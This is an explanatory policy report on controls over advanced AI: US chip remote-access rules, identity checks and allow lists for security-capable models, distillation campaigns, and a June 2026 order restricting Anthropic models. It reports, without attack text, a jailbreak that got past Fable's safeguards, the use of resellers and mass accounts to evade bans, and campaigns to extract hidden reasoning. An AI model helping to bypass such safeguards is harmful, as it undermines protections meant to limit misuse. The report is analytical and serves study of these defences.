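The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the supplier knows that the centre gives or will give restricted companies access to computing power with an "aggregate total processing performance" of more than 12,000,000. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The bureau will judge applications case by case.

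Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much calculation a chip can do:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. It counts as two operations, which is why the formula has a factor of 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits used to store each number. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, counting multiplications and additions separately, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips involved.

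At a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832 each, 758 H100s exceed the threshold of 12,000,000 by 656. If the chip's speed is rounded down to 1,978 trillion operations per second, its TPP falls to 15,824 and it takes 759 chips to reach the threshold. National Law Review makes the same conversion for other hardware.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
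| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

The law firm WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice as much each year without a licence. Whether 758 chips is a small number depends on what a company wants to do with them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Spread over 758 chips of similar speed, that is about 153 days, not counting experiments and failed runs. A company just below the threshold could therefore train a model like V3 in half a year, but would fall far behind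 developers who use tens of thousands of newer chips.

The threshold is based on computing capacity, regardless of how long a customer rents it. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for a day crosses the threshold with 24,000 chip-hours, while one who rents 700 for a year stays below it with about 6.1 million, roughly 255 times as much. A limit on total chip-hours would track the risk more closely, but providers would have to meter each customer's use and report it.

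#### Linked data centres

BIS adds together the capacity of linked data centres, so an operator can't escape the rule by dividing a customer's work among several of its buildings. Linked data centres share resources and balance workloads as a single unit, including through digital connections. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators to consider whether BIS would treat their sites as linked and whether to separate the computing that serves restricted companies.

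The rule doesn't combine what one company rents from unrelated providers, so it has the same gap as the paper logbooks pharmacies kept before NPLEx. A shared register of large customers could close the gap, but many governments would have to trust whoever ran it.

#### Who counts as a restricted company

The ultimate-parent test avoids some weaknesses of the Entity List. Nobody has to identify a company as dangerous in advance, and a new subsidiary is restricted from the day it opens. The exporter still has to trace the owners. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the required checks appear to cover control as well as ownership, so a Chinese investor with a minority stake could matter if that investor runs the company.

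This gives the rule much better coverage than a list but also produces many more false exclusions. A medical software firm with a Chinese parent falls under the same test as a supplier to the Chinese army. Few small firms will need 758 H100s, and larger ones can apply for a licence. But the test treats the location of a parent's headquarters as evidence of danger, much as the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models treated users' nationality.

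Under the rule, a data centre may also need a licence to serve a firm in an unrestricted country if that firm trains models for a restricted company or provides models to one, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Read literally, this could include an AI developer that rents chips abroad and sells access to its models to a Chinese-owned business. The data centre would then depend on the developer's account checks.

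BIS made an exception for systems that companies use only to rank or recommend products and content, such as those of online shops and social media. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. This use is large and mostly harmless, but the same chips can train a general model. The provider can't tell from a customer's identity what the customer does with the chips, so it would have to monitor their use.

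#### What sellers must find out

A chip seller can show that it lacked "knowledge" of a restricted use by collecting information about the data centre's KYC checks. It must learn, among other things, whether people or companies in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the centre's customers. If the centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a restricted use. The seller must resolve the doubt or obtain a licence before shipping.

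This presumption makes the exclusion list work more like an allow list, because missing information now blocks the sale. It should particularly affect data centre operators that had preferred to ask customers few questions.

It does less about a data centre that gives a false answer, or an honest one deceived by a customer's false papers. The seller mostly reviews checks the data centre has already made, so both may rely on the same company registration, and a shell company that deceives the data centre will probably deceive the seller too. Katten recommends contracts that forbid restricted use and resale, with rights to audit the customer and suspend service. An audit could reveal something the registration papers do not.

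If a data centre starts giving restricted companies computing power above the threshold after delivery, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs permission, even if the centre's current owner was not involved in the original purchase. Sellers must warn recipients about this in writing, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Centres that already served restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they may face restrictions on future purchases.

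The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use. BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Recipients with a parent company in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports naming the parties and the quantity shipped, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Those reports would form a registry of sorts for chips that enter the five countries under American ownership. The exemption doesn't cover the worldwide rule on renting, so American cloud companies must also consider who the customers of their foreign data centres are.

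The new rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have never left the country. The customer checks proposed in 2024 would have covered a Chinese company renting from one. The government has imposed stricter duties on a data centre in Johor than on one in Virginia, although the computing power is the same. The gap is less serious because the authorities can more easily question and search American providers, but doing so is of little use if nobody has recorded who the customer is.

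### Disputes over the rule

Lawyers for the industry have questioned whether BIS had the authority to issue the rule. Congress gave the bureau power over exports of goods, software and technology, and BIS itself had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend that power to cloud services. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. WilmerHale observes that BIS claims much of the same authority in the new rule without it. BIS can answer that it still regulates the chip and only attaches conditions to its use. That argument is weaker for a foreign data centre that bought its chips years ago than for a new shipment.

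BIS also claims that some renting was already illegal. It says chips exported since 2023 were "for" a restricted company if that company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it urges firms that broke the rules on this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past deals contestable, and companies that relied on BIS's earlier advice about computing services have good reason to feel wronged. Customer checks are more likely to work if data centres expect no punishment for honest disclosure, but the new interpretation of old deals gives them a reason to say as little as possible.

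The government was divided as well. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026) that they had never seen this before. The rule's origin matters for enforcement because BIS, which did not write it, has to review the licences and investigate violations.

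Even legitimate operators in South-East Asia expect delays. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, predicted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that new projects with Chinese links would wait for months and that lenders would hold back money while delivery dates for the chips were uncertain. Telecoms companies and research institutes that want their own chips also need licences, while those that rent from an American cloud provider are less affected. The rule therefore gives American providers an advantage over local competitors that is unrelated to how carefully either checks its customers.

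Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that Singapore's government says it does not condone companies using their links to the country to get around other countries' laws. The government is also in talks with the United States about "trusted access" for Singaporean companies. An allow list of well-run data centres would be a sensible way to reduce the damage to honest operators. The United States had written one into its AI Diffusion Rule, but the new rule abolished that rule entirely.

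Malaysia has promised to comply and to tell data centres not to serve blacklisted firms. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the rule could lower the country's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in its worst case, in which data centres are disrupted for six months and a quarter of the capacity under construction is delayed. Malaysia's economy was growing at about 5 per cent, so the loss would be noticeable but modest.

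Supporters of tighter controls think the rule was overdue. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed it in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as closing a loophole that China had exploited for years. Supporters have a strong argument on consistency, since it makes little sense for the United States to refuse to sell a company a chip because of what the company might train, but let it rent the same chip across the border.

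The same argument is hard to reconcile with the government's own policy, which since January 2026 has allowed case-by-case sales of H200-class chips to China. A Chinese company might now get a licence to own hundreds of H200s in Shenzhen while a data-centre operator in Kuala Lumpur is still waiting for a licence to rent it the same chips. Josh Gilbert, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, suggested to CNA that the rule could become a bargaining chip in Trump's talks with President Xi Jinping, as the Affiliates Rule already has.

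Nvidia has long argued that export controls give the Chinese market to Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. The continuing demand for smuggled and rented American chips suggests that Chinese chips are not yet an adequate substitute. If they become one, customer checks on American hardware will lose much of their effect, even if exporters accurately trace its owners and users.

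## Identity checks and account bans at AI companies

Like a company that rents out chips, an AI company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor its customers and cut them off. But it knows most of them only by an email address and a payment card. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest American developers, now use allow lists for their riskiest capabilities and check the identity of some ordinary account holders. They have also banned tens of thousands of other accounts.

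### OpenAI's allow list for security work

People who defend computer systems and people who attack them both ask AI models to find weaknesses in software and to write code that proves a weakness is real. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities in a program could lead to a repair or a break-in. If a model refuses all such requests, people who fix software can't use it for this work.

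OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, together with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Users who proved their identity would get fewer refusals when doing security work. In April OpenAI added more tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for the highest tier that it had trained to refuse less. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Individuals submit a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processes (Willison, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the change as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets their most sensitive capabilities.

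The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers above ordinary access, Blue and Red. OpenAI described it this way at the end of November 2026.

| | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Adults, organisations and governments | Businesses and similar organisations, but not individuals |
| Intended work | Secure programming and code review | Sorting and fixing vulnerabilities, analysing malware, responding to incidents | Authorised break-in tests and controlled vulnerability research |
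| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Normal refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models | Normal refusals | Normal refusals in most cases | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Only with a separate approval |

An independent researcher who gets into Blue therefore gains nothing on OpenAI's newest general models and can't use the specialised ones at all.

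According to OpenAI's instructions, an applicant on the individual route needs a paid plan and at least two secure ways to sign in, one of them a physical hardware key, before he can verify his identity. OpenAI may still refuse him after that. Existing individual users had until 1 October 2026 to get a hardware key. The stricter sign-in rules also switch off passwords and recovery by email, so someone who loses his keys and recovery codes may lose the account permanently.

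Hardware keys make sense here because an approved account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. The keys protect the account against phishing, but they don't stop its owner from lending it to someone else.

OpenAI asks organisations applying for access about their security work, the tasks they want help with and the workspace they will use. An administrator there must submit the application and later chooses which employees get access. OpenAI therefore relies on the employer to know its staff, whereas the FBI checks every scientist who works with anthrax.

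### What OpenAI restricts after approval

Approved users get fewer refusals because OpenAI relaxes, but doesn't switch off, the classifiers that automatically check for dangerous requests. Some requests still fail even in the Red tier. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) lists activities that the safeguards still block, including stealing credentials, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems.

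OpenAI illustrated the tiers with a software flaw that was already public. When a user asked for a working demonstration of the flaw, GPT-5.5 refused an ordinary account but helped an approved one. It refused the approved account as well when the user asked it to try the demonstration on a live machine. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the more permissive model, built the demonstration and broke into a test service.

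A request for help attacking a machine does not prove that the user has permission to attack it. OpenAI writes that wider access will require more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have authorisation. An ID check helps establish who the user is, but for the targets and the authorisation, the company has to rely on the applicant's promises and on what it can see the applicant doing.

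OpenAI therefore restricts access where it would see little of how its models are used. Some business customers have an agreement under which OpenAI keeps no record of their requests. Approval for Daybreak doesn't include such an agreement. An organisation that has one and wants GPT-6 Cyber must set up a separate form of safety processing and connect from internet addresses it has registered in advance. The setting that reduces refusals is off by default, and the user has to turn it on for work that needs it.

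Daybreak is for internal use, so an approved company can't resell access or build it into a product for its own customers. Security firms that want to use the models on behalf of clients have a separate partner programme, whose members include Accenture, IBM, Cisco and Cloudflare. The client gets the results of the work but never direct access to the model, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). Depending on the job, the safeguards can include logs, monitoring and an agreed list of systems to test. A reviewer can compare the model's activity with that list, which wouldn't be possible with identity documents alone.

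The first specialised models differed from ordinary ones more in what they were allowed to help with than in how capable they were. OpenAI wrote that it did not intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. Anyone who could bypass GPT-5.5's refusals would therefore have got much the same help without applying, so the effectiveness of this kind of allow list depends on the safeguards on accounts outside it.

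### Project Glasswing and other allow lists

Anthropic took a narrower approach. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, and released it only to organisations it had selected. The first members of this programme, Project Glasswing, included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI's new tiers came a week later, and SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) presented them as a reply. Anthropic has since extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

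A company can look closely at 150 organisations, talk to their security teams and notice if one behaves oddly. Thousands of individuals are too many to check this way, so OpenAI needs automated checks, which an impostor is more likely to pass. Anthropic's approach misses important people, because much of the world's software depends on small projects that a few volunteers maintain, and few of them will appear on a list of 150. Anthropic partly addressed this with a separate Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals can apply for fewer restrictions on its less dangerous models.

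In 2025, Google offered Sec-Gemini, an experimental security model, to selected organisations and professionals for research. In August of that year, OpenAI announced a special access programme for biology alongside GPT-5. Vetted institutions working on biodefence and life sciences could get detailed answers to questions that the ordinary model declines to answer, but not help with making weapons. This kind of vetting suits biology better than computer security, because biology researchers usually work in institutions with biosafety officers, while a talented hacker may have no employer.

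### Identity checks on ordinary accounts

In April 2026, Anthropic also began asking some ordinary users of Claude, its AI assistant, for identification. They have to show a government photo ID and may have to take a selfie, and Persona again runs the check. Anthropic said the checks were meant to prevent abuse, enforce its usage policies and meet legal obligations. In June it announced that it would also use them in appeals against bans.

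OpenAI had introduced a similar check in April 2025 for organisations that build software on its most advanced models. One ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. As with the limit on cold medicine, a group can get around this by using several members' IDs.

An ID can help an honest user appeal a mass ban because it shows that a real person holds the account, but it can't show what that person asked the model to do. A wrongly banned user also has to give the company more personal data to get the account back.

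The most concrete privacy objection is that ID photos can leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users from an outside contractor. The users had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age. Anthropic says that its verification contractor Persona stores the images, may use them only to verify people and prevent fraud, and doesn't pass them on for training AI models. These limits would reduce the damage from misuse by the companies themselves, but they might not prevent a leak, since Discord's contractor had also received the photos for a narrow purpose.

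A second objection is that once an account is tied to a passport, a court or government can demand a named person's conversations, and people tell AI assistants about their illnesses, legal troubles and political views. Promises about how photos are stored don't remove this risk. A company could reduce it by asking for ID only when a user wants a dangerous capability, and by keeping the result of the check instead of the document.

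### Mass accounts and the copying of models

Many of the bans AI companies have reported were for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that outsiders can also use distillation to copy a model's capabilities without its safety measures, and that the technique's legitimate uses make this hard to police.

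Distillation defeats a safeguard that checks one request at a time, because each request may be harmless. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a second model trained on many ordinary answers about programming and security could learn skills that also work for attacks. Thousands of similar requests from accounts that seem to act together reveal a distillation campaign.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The developers got around this by buying access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released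 a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a campaign to extract its model's hidden reasoning, the working that the model produces before an answer and that users don't normally see. The activity began on 1 July and jumped on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI connected the activity to a cluster of more than 15,000 users and ended the campaign by 28 July.

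The companies' evidence about who was responsible varies. Anthropic wrote that technical records matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and that, in some cases, other companies had seen the same actors. OpenAI attributed only a core group of accounts to people associated with Moonshot, and Johnson (2026) observed in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence. Moonshot had denied in July building its Kimi K3 model by distillation. China's commerce ministry also rejected American accusations as having no factual or legal basis, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

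The American companies have commercial reasons to publicise these campaigns. Their terms forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing ones. Cheap imitations reduce their sales, so a ban for distillation may protect a company's profits as much as the public. Anthropic also used its February post to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported. These motives don't make the accusations false, and CNAS (2026), the think tank that estimated chip smuggling, notes that Google has documented similar activity without naming anyone.

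### What a count of bans can show

The campaigns differ greatly in activity per account. The radio station 93.5 The Lloyd reported the figures for Alibaba, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reported those for Moonshot's ten-day operation. Both sets of figures come from Anthropic's September threat report.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges or requests | Average per account |
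|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on Claude, reported in February 2026 | about 24,000 | over 16 million | about 670 |
| Alibaba on Claude, May to July 2026 | over 3,500 | over 151 million | about 43,000 |
| Moonshot on Claude, ten days | 5,380 | nearly 300,000 | about 56 |
| Unknown mix of operators on OpenAI's models, 24–25 July 2026 | over 4,000 | 16,000 | about 4 |

Alibaba's average may be too high, because 3,500 could be the number of accounts at the campaign's peak rather than the total. Even so, Alibaba took roughly nine times as much as the three developers in the February report, with far fewer accounts. The number of accounts a company bans is therefore a poor measure of how much copying it prevented.

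The February figures show that the bans failed to keep the operators out. Anthropic wrote that a new account replaced each banned one, and Just Security reports that this happened within hours. Such a ban adds an account to an exclusion list, but an account is even easier to replace than a shell company.

Bans can still make copying more expensive. Roughly,

cost per exchange = normal price + (cost of a new account ÷ exchanges before the ban)

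Suppose, for illustration, that a false account costs $5. If it lasts for 670 exchanges, the account adds less than one cent to the cost of each. If the company bans it after ten, it adds 50 cents. If an identity check also raised the price of an account to $50, the added cost would be $5 per exchange. Fast bans and identity checks therefore reinforce each other, at least against someone who needs millions of answers. They offer little protection against someone who needs only a few, because one account may be enough.

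Anthropic now bans accounts faster, sometimes less than two hours after a campaign starts, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. It has also tightened checks on educational accounts, start-ups and security research programmes, which it found were the most common routes for setting up false accounts. The abuse of security research programmes complicates trusted access, because relaxing the rules for security researchers gives attackers a reason to pose as them.

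In November OpenAI reported that it takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation, and that the activity had increased over the summer, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. Ten thousand a week would be more than half a million accounts a year, but nobody outside the company can say how many people that represents. A rising count could mean more attacks, better detection or the same operators coming back more often. The count also leaves out accounts OpenAI never noticed and customers who moved to another provider. The count of blocked cold medicine sales has similar limits.

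The count also doesn't separate correct bans from mistakes. Anthropic claims a false positive rate below 0.1 per cent for the system that blocks distillation, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. At a rate of 0.05 per cent, the system would wrongly block 50,000 of every 100 million harmless requests. KultureGeek reports that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, to make repeated attempts expensive. That is a reasonable deterrent, but customers flagged by mistake also pay.

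Changes to the models themselves, which protect against misuse from any account regardless of who owns it, seem to have reduced copying more than bans did. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the amount of data harvested fell by around 90 to 99 per cent after Anthropic restricted access to Claude's reasoning and blocked networks of accounts. In OpenAI's internal tests, automated attacks on reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54 per cent of the time against the original GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

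However, both companies measured their own success, and KultureGeek points out that no outside auditor has confirmed Anthropic's figures. OpenAI's test used attacks that its own software devised, and a real operator may think of others. Neither result covers the ordinary answers that any customer can still collect.

### Sharing warning signs

A network that one company bans can move to another, so the companies have begun to exchange information. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported in April 2026 that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, and the others declined to comment. Anthropic had already written in February that it shared technical indicators with other developers, cloud providers and the authorities.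 OpenAI also shared its findings on the July campaign with the Forum and government channels.

DNA synthesis companies also have to decide whether to tell one another which customers they have refused. The decision is easier for AI companies in one respect, because they can share technical signs of coordinated activity, such as an internet address or payment service, without naming a customer or revealing what the customer asked. But these signs are less precise than names. Many unrelated people may use the same address or service, so companies that all block it could shut out innocent customers.

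Anthropic also reports sharing intelligence about more serious misuse. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and biology. The argument for sharing is stronger in these cases, since someone who seeks help with a biological weapon will do more harm than a company that wants a cheaper chatbot. Sharing in these cases also avoids most of the competition-law problem that DNA companies face, which is more serious when the refused customer is a rival developer.

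### Does the vetting work?

OpenAI's announcements of Trusted Access and Daybreak cite no independent evaluation of whether the vetting keeps dangerous people out. They also omit how many applicants the company has refused, how many of those were genuine defenders, and how many approved users later misused the models. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether the vetting is careful or approves nearly anyone with valid identification.

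Some outside evidence suggests that approved users do useful work. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and CERT-EU, which protects EU institutions, reviewed 27 software projects with several AI models, including OpenAI models accessed through Daybreak. The software's maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws they found and confirmed 95 per cent of them, according to OpenAI. Poland's national response team found six flaws in a widely used router system, and the manufacturer fixed them. These results support giving the models to European security agencies, but nobody doubted those agencies' identities, so the results don't show how well the checks work on an unknown applicant.

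Researchers could test that much as Findley and his colleagues tested company-formation firms. With OpenAI's consent, testers could apply to Daybreak with sound and doubtful stories and count how many of each were approved. A second test could measure how long an approved tester can misuse a model before anyone notices, and this test matters more for people with clean records.

### Who counts as a defender

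Differential access means giving defenders a capability earlier or more fully than everyone else. The main argument is that a new model will find security flaws whoever uses it, so defenders should have time to fix them first. In February, OpenAI expected that many models with strong hacking capabilities, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. If so, denying everyone access would only delay attacks and leave the flaws unfixed.

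Differential access helps most where defenders are already well organised, because they have to install fixes before their head start ends. A three-month lead helps a cloud company that installs a fix within a week, but not a hospital that takes a year to update its machines. The hospital may be worse off if attackers can use the published fix to find the flaw.

It is also unclear how much defenders need special permission. By April 2026 OpenAI's Codex Security, a tool for finding and fixing flaws in code, had contributed to more than 3,000 fixes of serious vulnerabilities. OpenAI recommends ordinary models with some refusals relaxed for most security work, and reserves the specialised models for tasks such as simulated attacks. The benefit of access to the top tier, and the harm of being excluded from it, may therefore be smaller than the announcements suggest.

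The case against companies choosing the defenders is partly about fairness. OpenAI wrote in April that it wanted to avoid deciding arbitrarily who gets access, and that it didn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised objective criteria such as identity verification. By November, however, it was also judging each applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem, and it had closed the Red tier to individual applications. An established firm can demonstrate that ability much more easily than a student in Nairobi who finds flaws in his spare time. OpenAI can defend the change because its newer models are more dangerous and a firm with a reputation and a legal department has more to lose from misuse. But favouring such firms is a judgement about who deserves trust, which identity verification can't settle.

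The word "defender" can be interpreted broadly. NATO, whose members also carry out cyberattacks, uses OpenAI's models to protect its networks. Participants in Crossed Swords, an exercise that trains teams in offensive operations, used Daybreak in 2026. Most people in NATO countries will see nothing wrong with this, but a government outside the alliance could reasonably object to calling these users defenders.

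Companies also have a conflict of interest because they sell other products to many of the firms they approve, and they could refuse a critic or a competitor without explaining why. OpenAI states that no contract or purchase guarantees access. This is the right rule, but only OpenAI can check whether it is followed. Letting a government decide also causes problems. In June 2026, a US order barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models.

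Several countries already have organisations that accredit professional penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission. Such a body could take over part of the vetting by vouching for a tester's skills and record to every AI company at once, much as a biosafety officer vouches for a scientist who orders DNA. It could also publish its refusal rate and hear appeals. It could not guarantee that accredited testers will stay honest, so AI companies would have to keep monitoring what they do.

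## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two AI models

AI companies normally decide who can use their riskiest models. In June 2026, the US government overrode Anthropic's decisions by ordering it to bar foreign nationals from its two newest models. The order excluded people by legal status, so officials did not have to compile a list of names. It left all customers, including Americans, without the models for two weeks.

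### From release to withdrawal and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners in Project Glasswing could use it.

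Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that got past some of Fable's safeguards. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before supplying either model to any foreign country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and it disabled both models for every customer that evening. Its older models stayed available.

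Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, gave "to ensure compliance" as the only reason for cutting off Americans too. Journalists and lawyers gave a fuller explanation. The Next Web (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time. The company confirmed this on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), in almost the same words. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* says the company had no way of checking nationality at all, but Anthropic's wording leaves open whether a slower check would have worked.

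On 26 June a second letter allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and users began to regain access to Fable the next day. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, which included reporting malicious activity to the government and working with it on security for future models.

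### Two accounts of the same jailbreak

Lutnick's letter warned that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave a fuller defence, in which the order was a last resort. According to the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable, and that the company had refused.

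Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only a few minor software flaws. In one case Fable also wrote code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and reported that all of them could produce the same demonstration. If so, blocking Fable did little to keep that capability from a foreign intelligence service, which could have used Kimi. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but it named the models, so outsiders can easily check the claim. The tests also covered only what Amazon found, and a better jailbreak might have exposed more of what Mythos can do.

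Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. When a member of Congress asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). She also asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, and he said this work belonged to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the company improved them and found them extraordinarily strong.

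The government's motives for the June order were harder to judge because of its dispute with Anthropic. In February, President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it tried to prevent their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the June order as further punishment. Others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising Mythos as too dangerous to release widely. Neither view can be ruled out, but the quick settlement suggests that officials wanted changes from the company more than a lasting ban.

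The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It has also increased the number of harmless programming requests that are blocked. Unlike the nationality rule, the classifier works the same way for Americans and foreigners.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. Such a letter takes effect immediately and needs no public consultation. The government has regularly sent them to chip exporters about particular foreign customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. A letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented. Kessler told Congress that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review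 licence applications, did not have to approve the letter.

The letter cited two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. It is hard to see how the second power justifies denying a hospital in Canada access to the models. The government could argue that hostile users hide behind accounts in friendly countries, as the resellers who supplied Claude to Chinese developers show, but the same argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost any online product.

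The restriction on foreigners inside the United States depends on the concept of a "deemed export". If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A laboratory that shows controlled designs to a visiting French engineer is therefore treated as exporting them to France.

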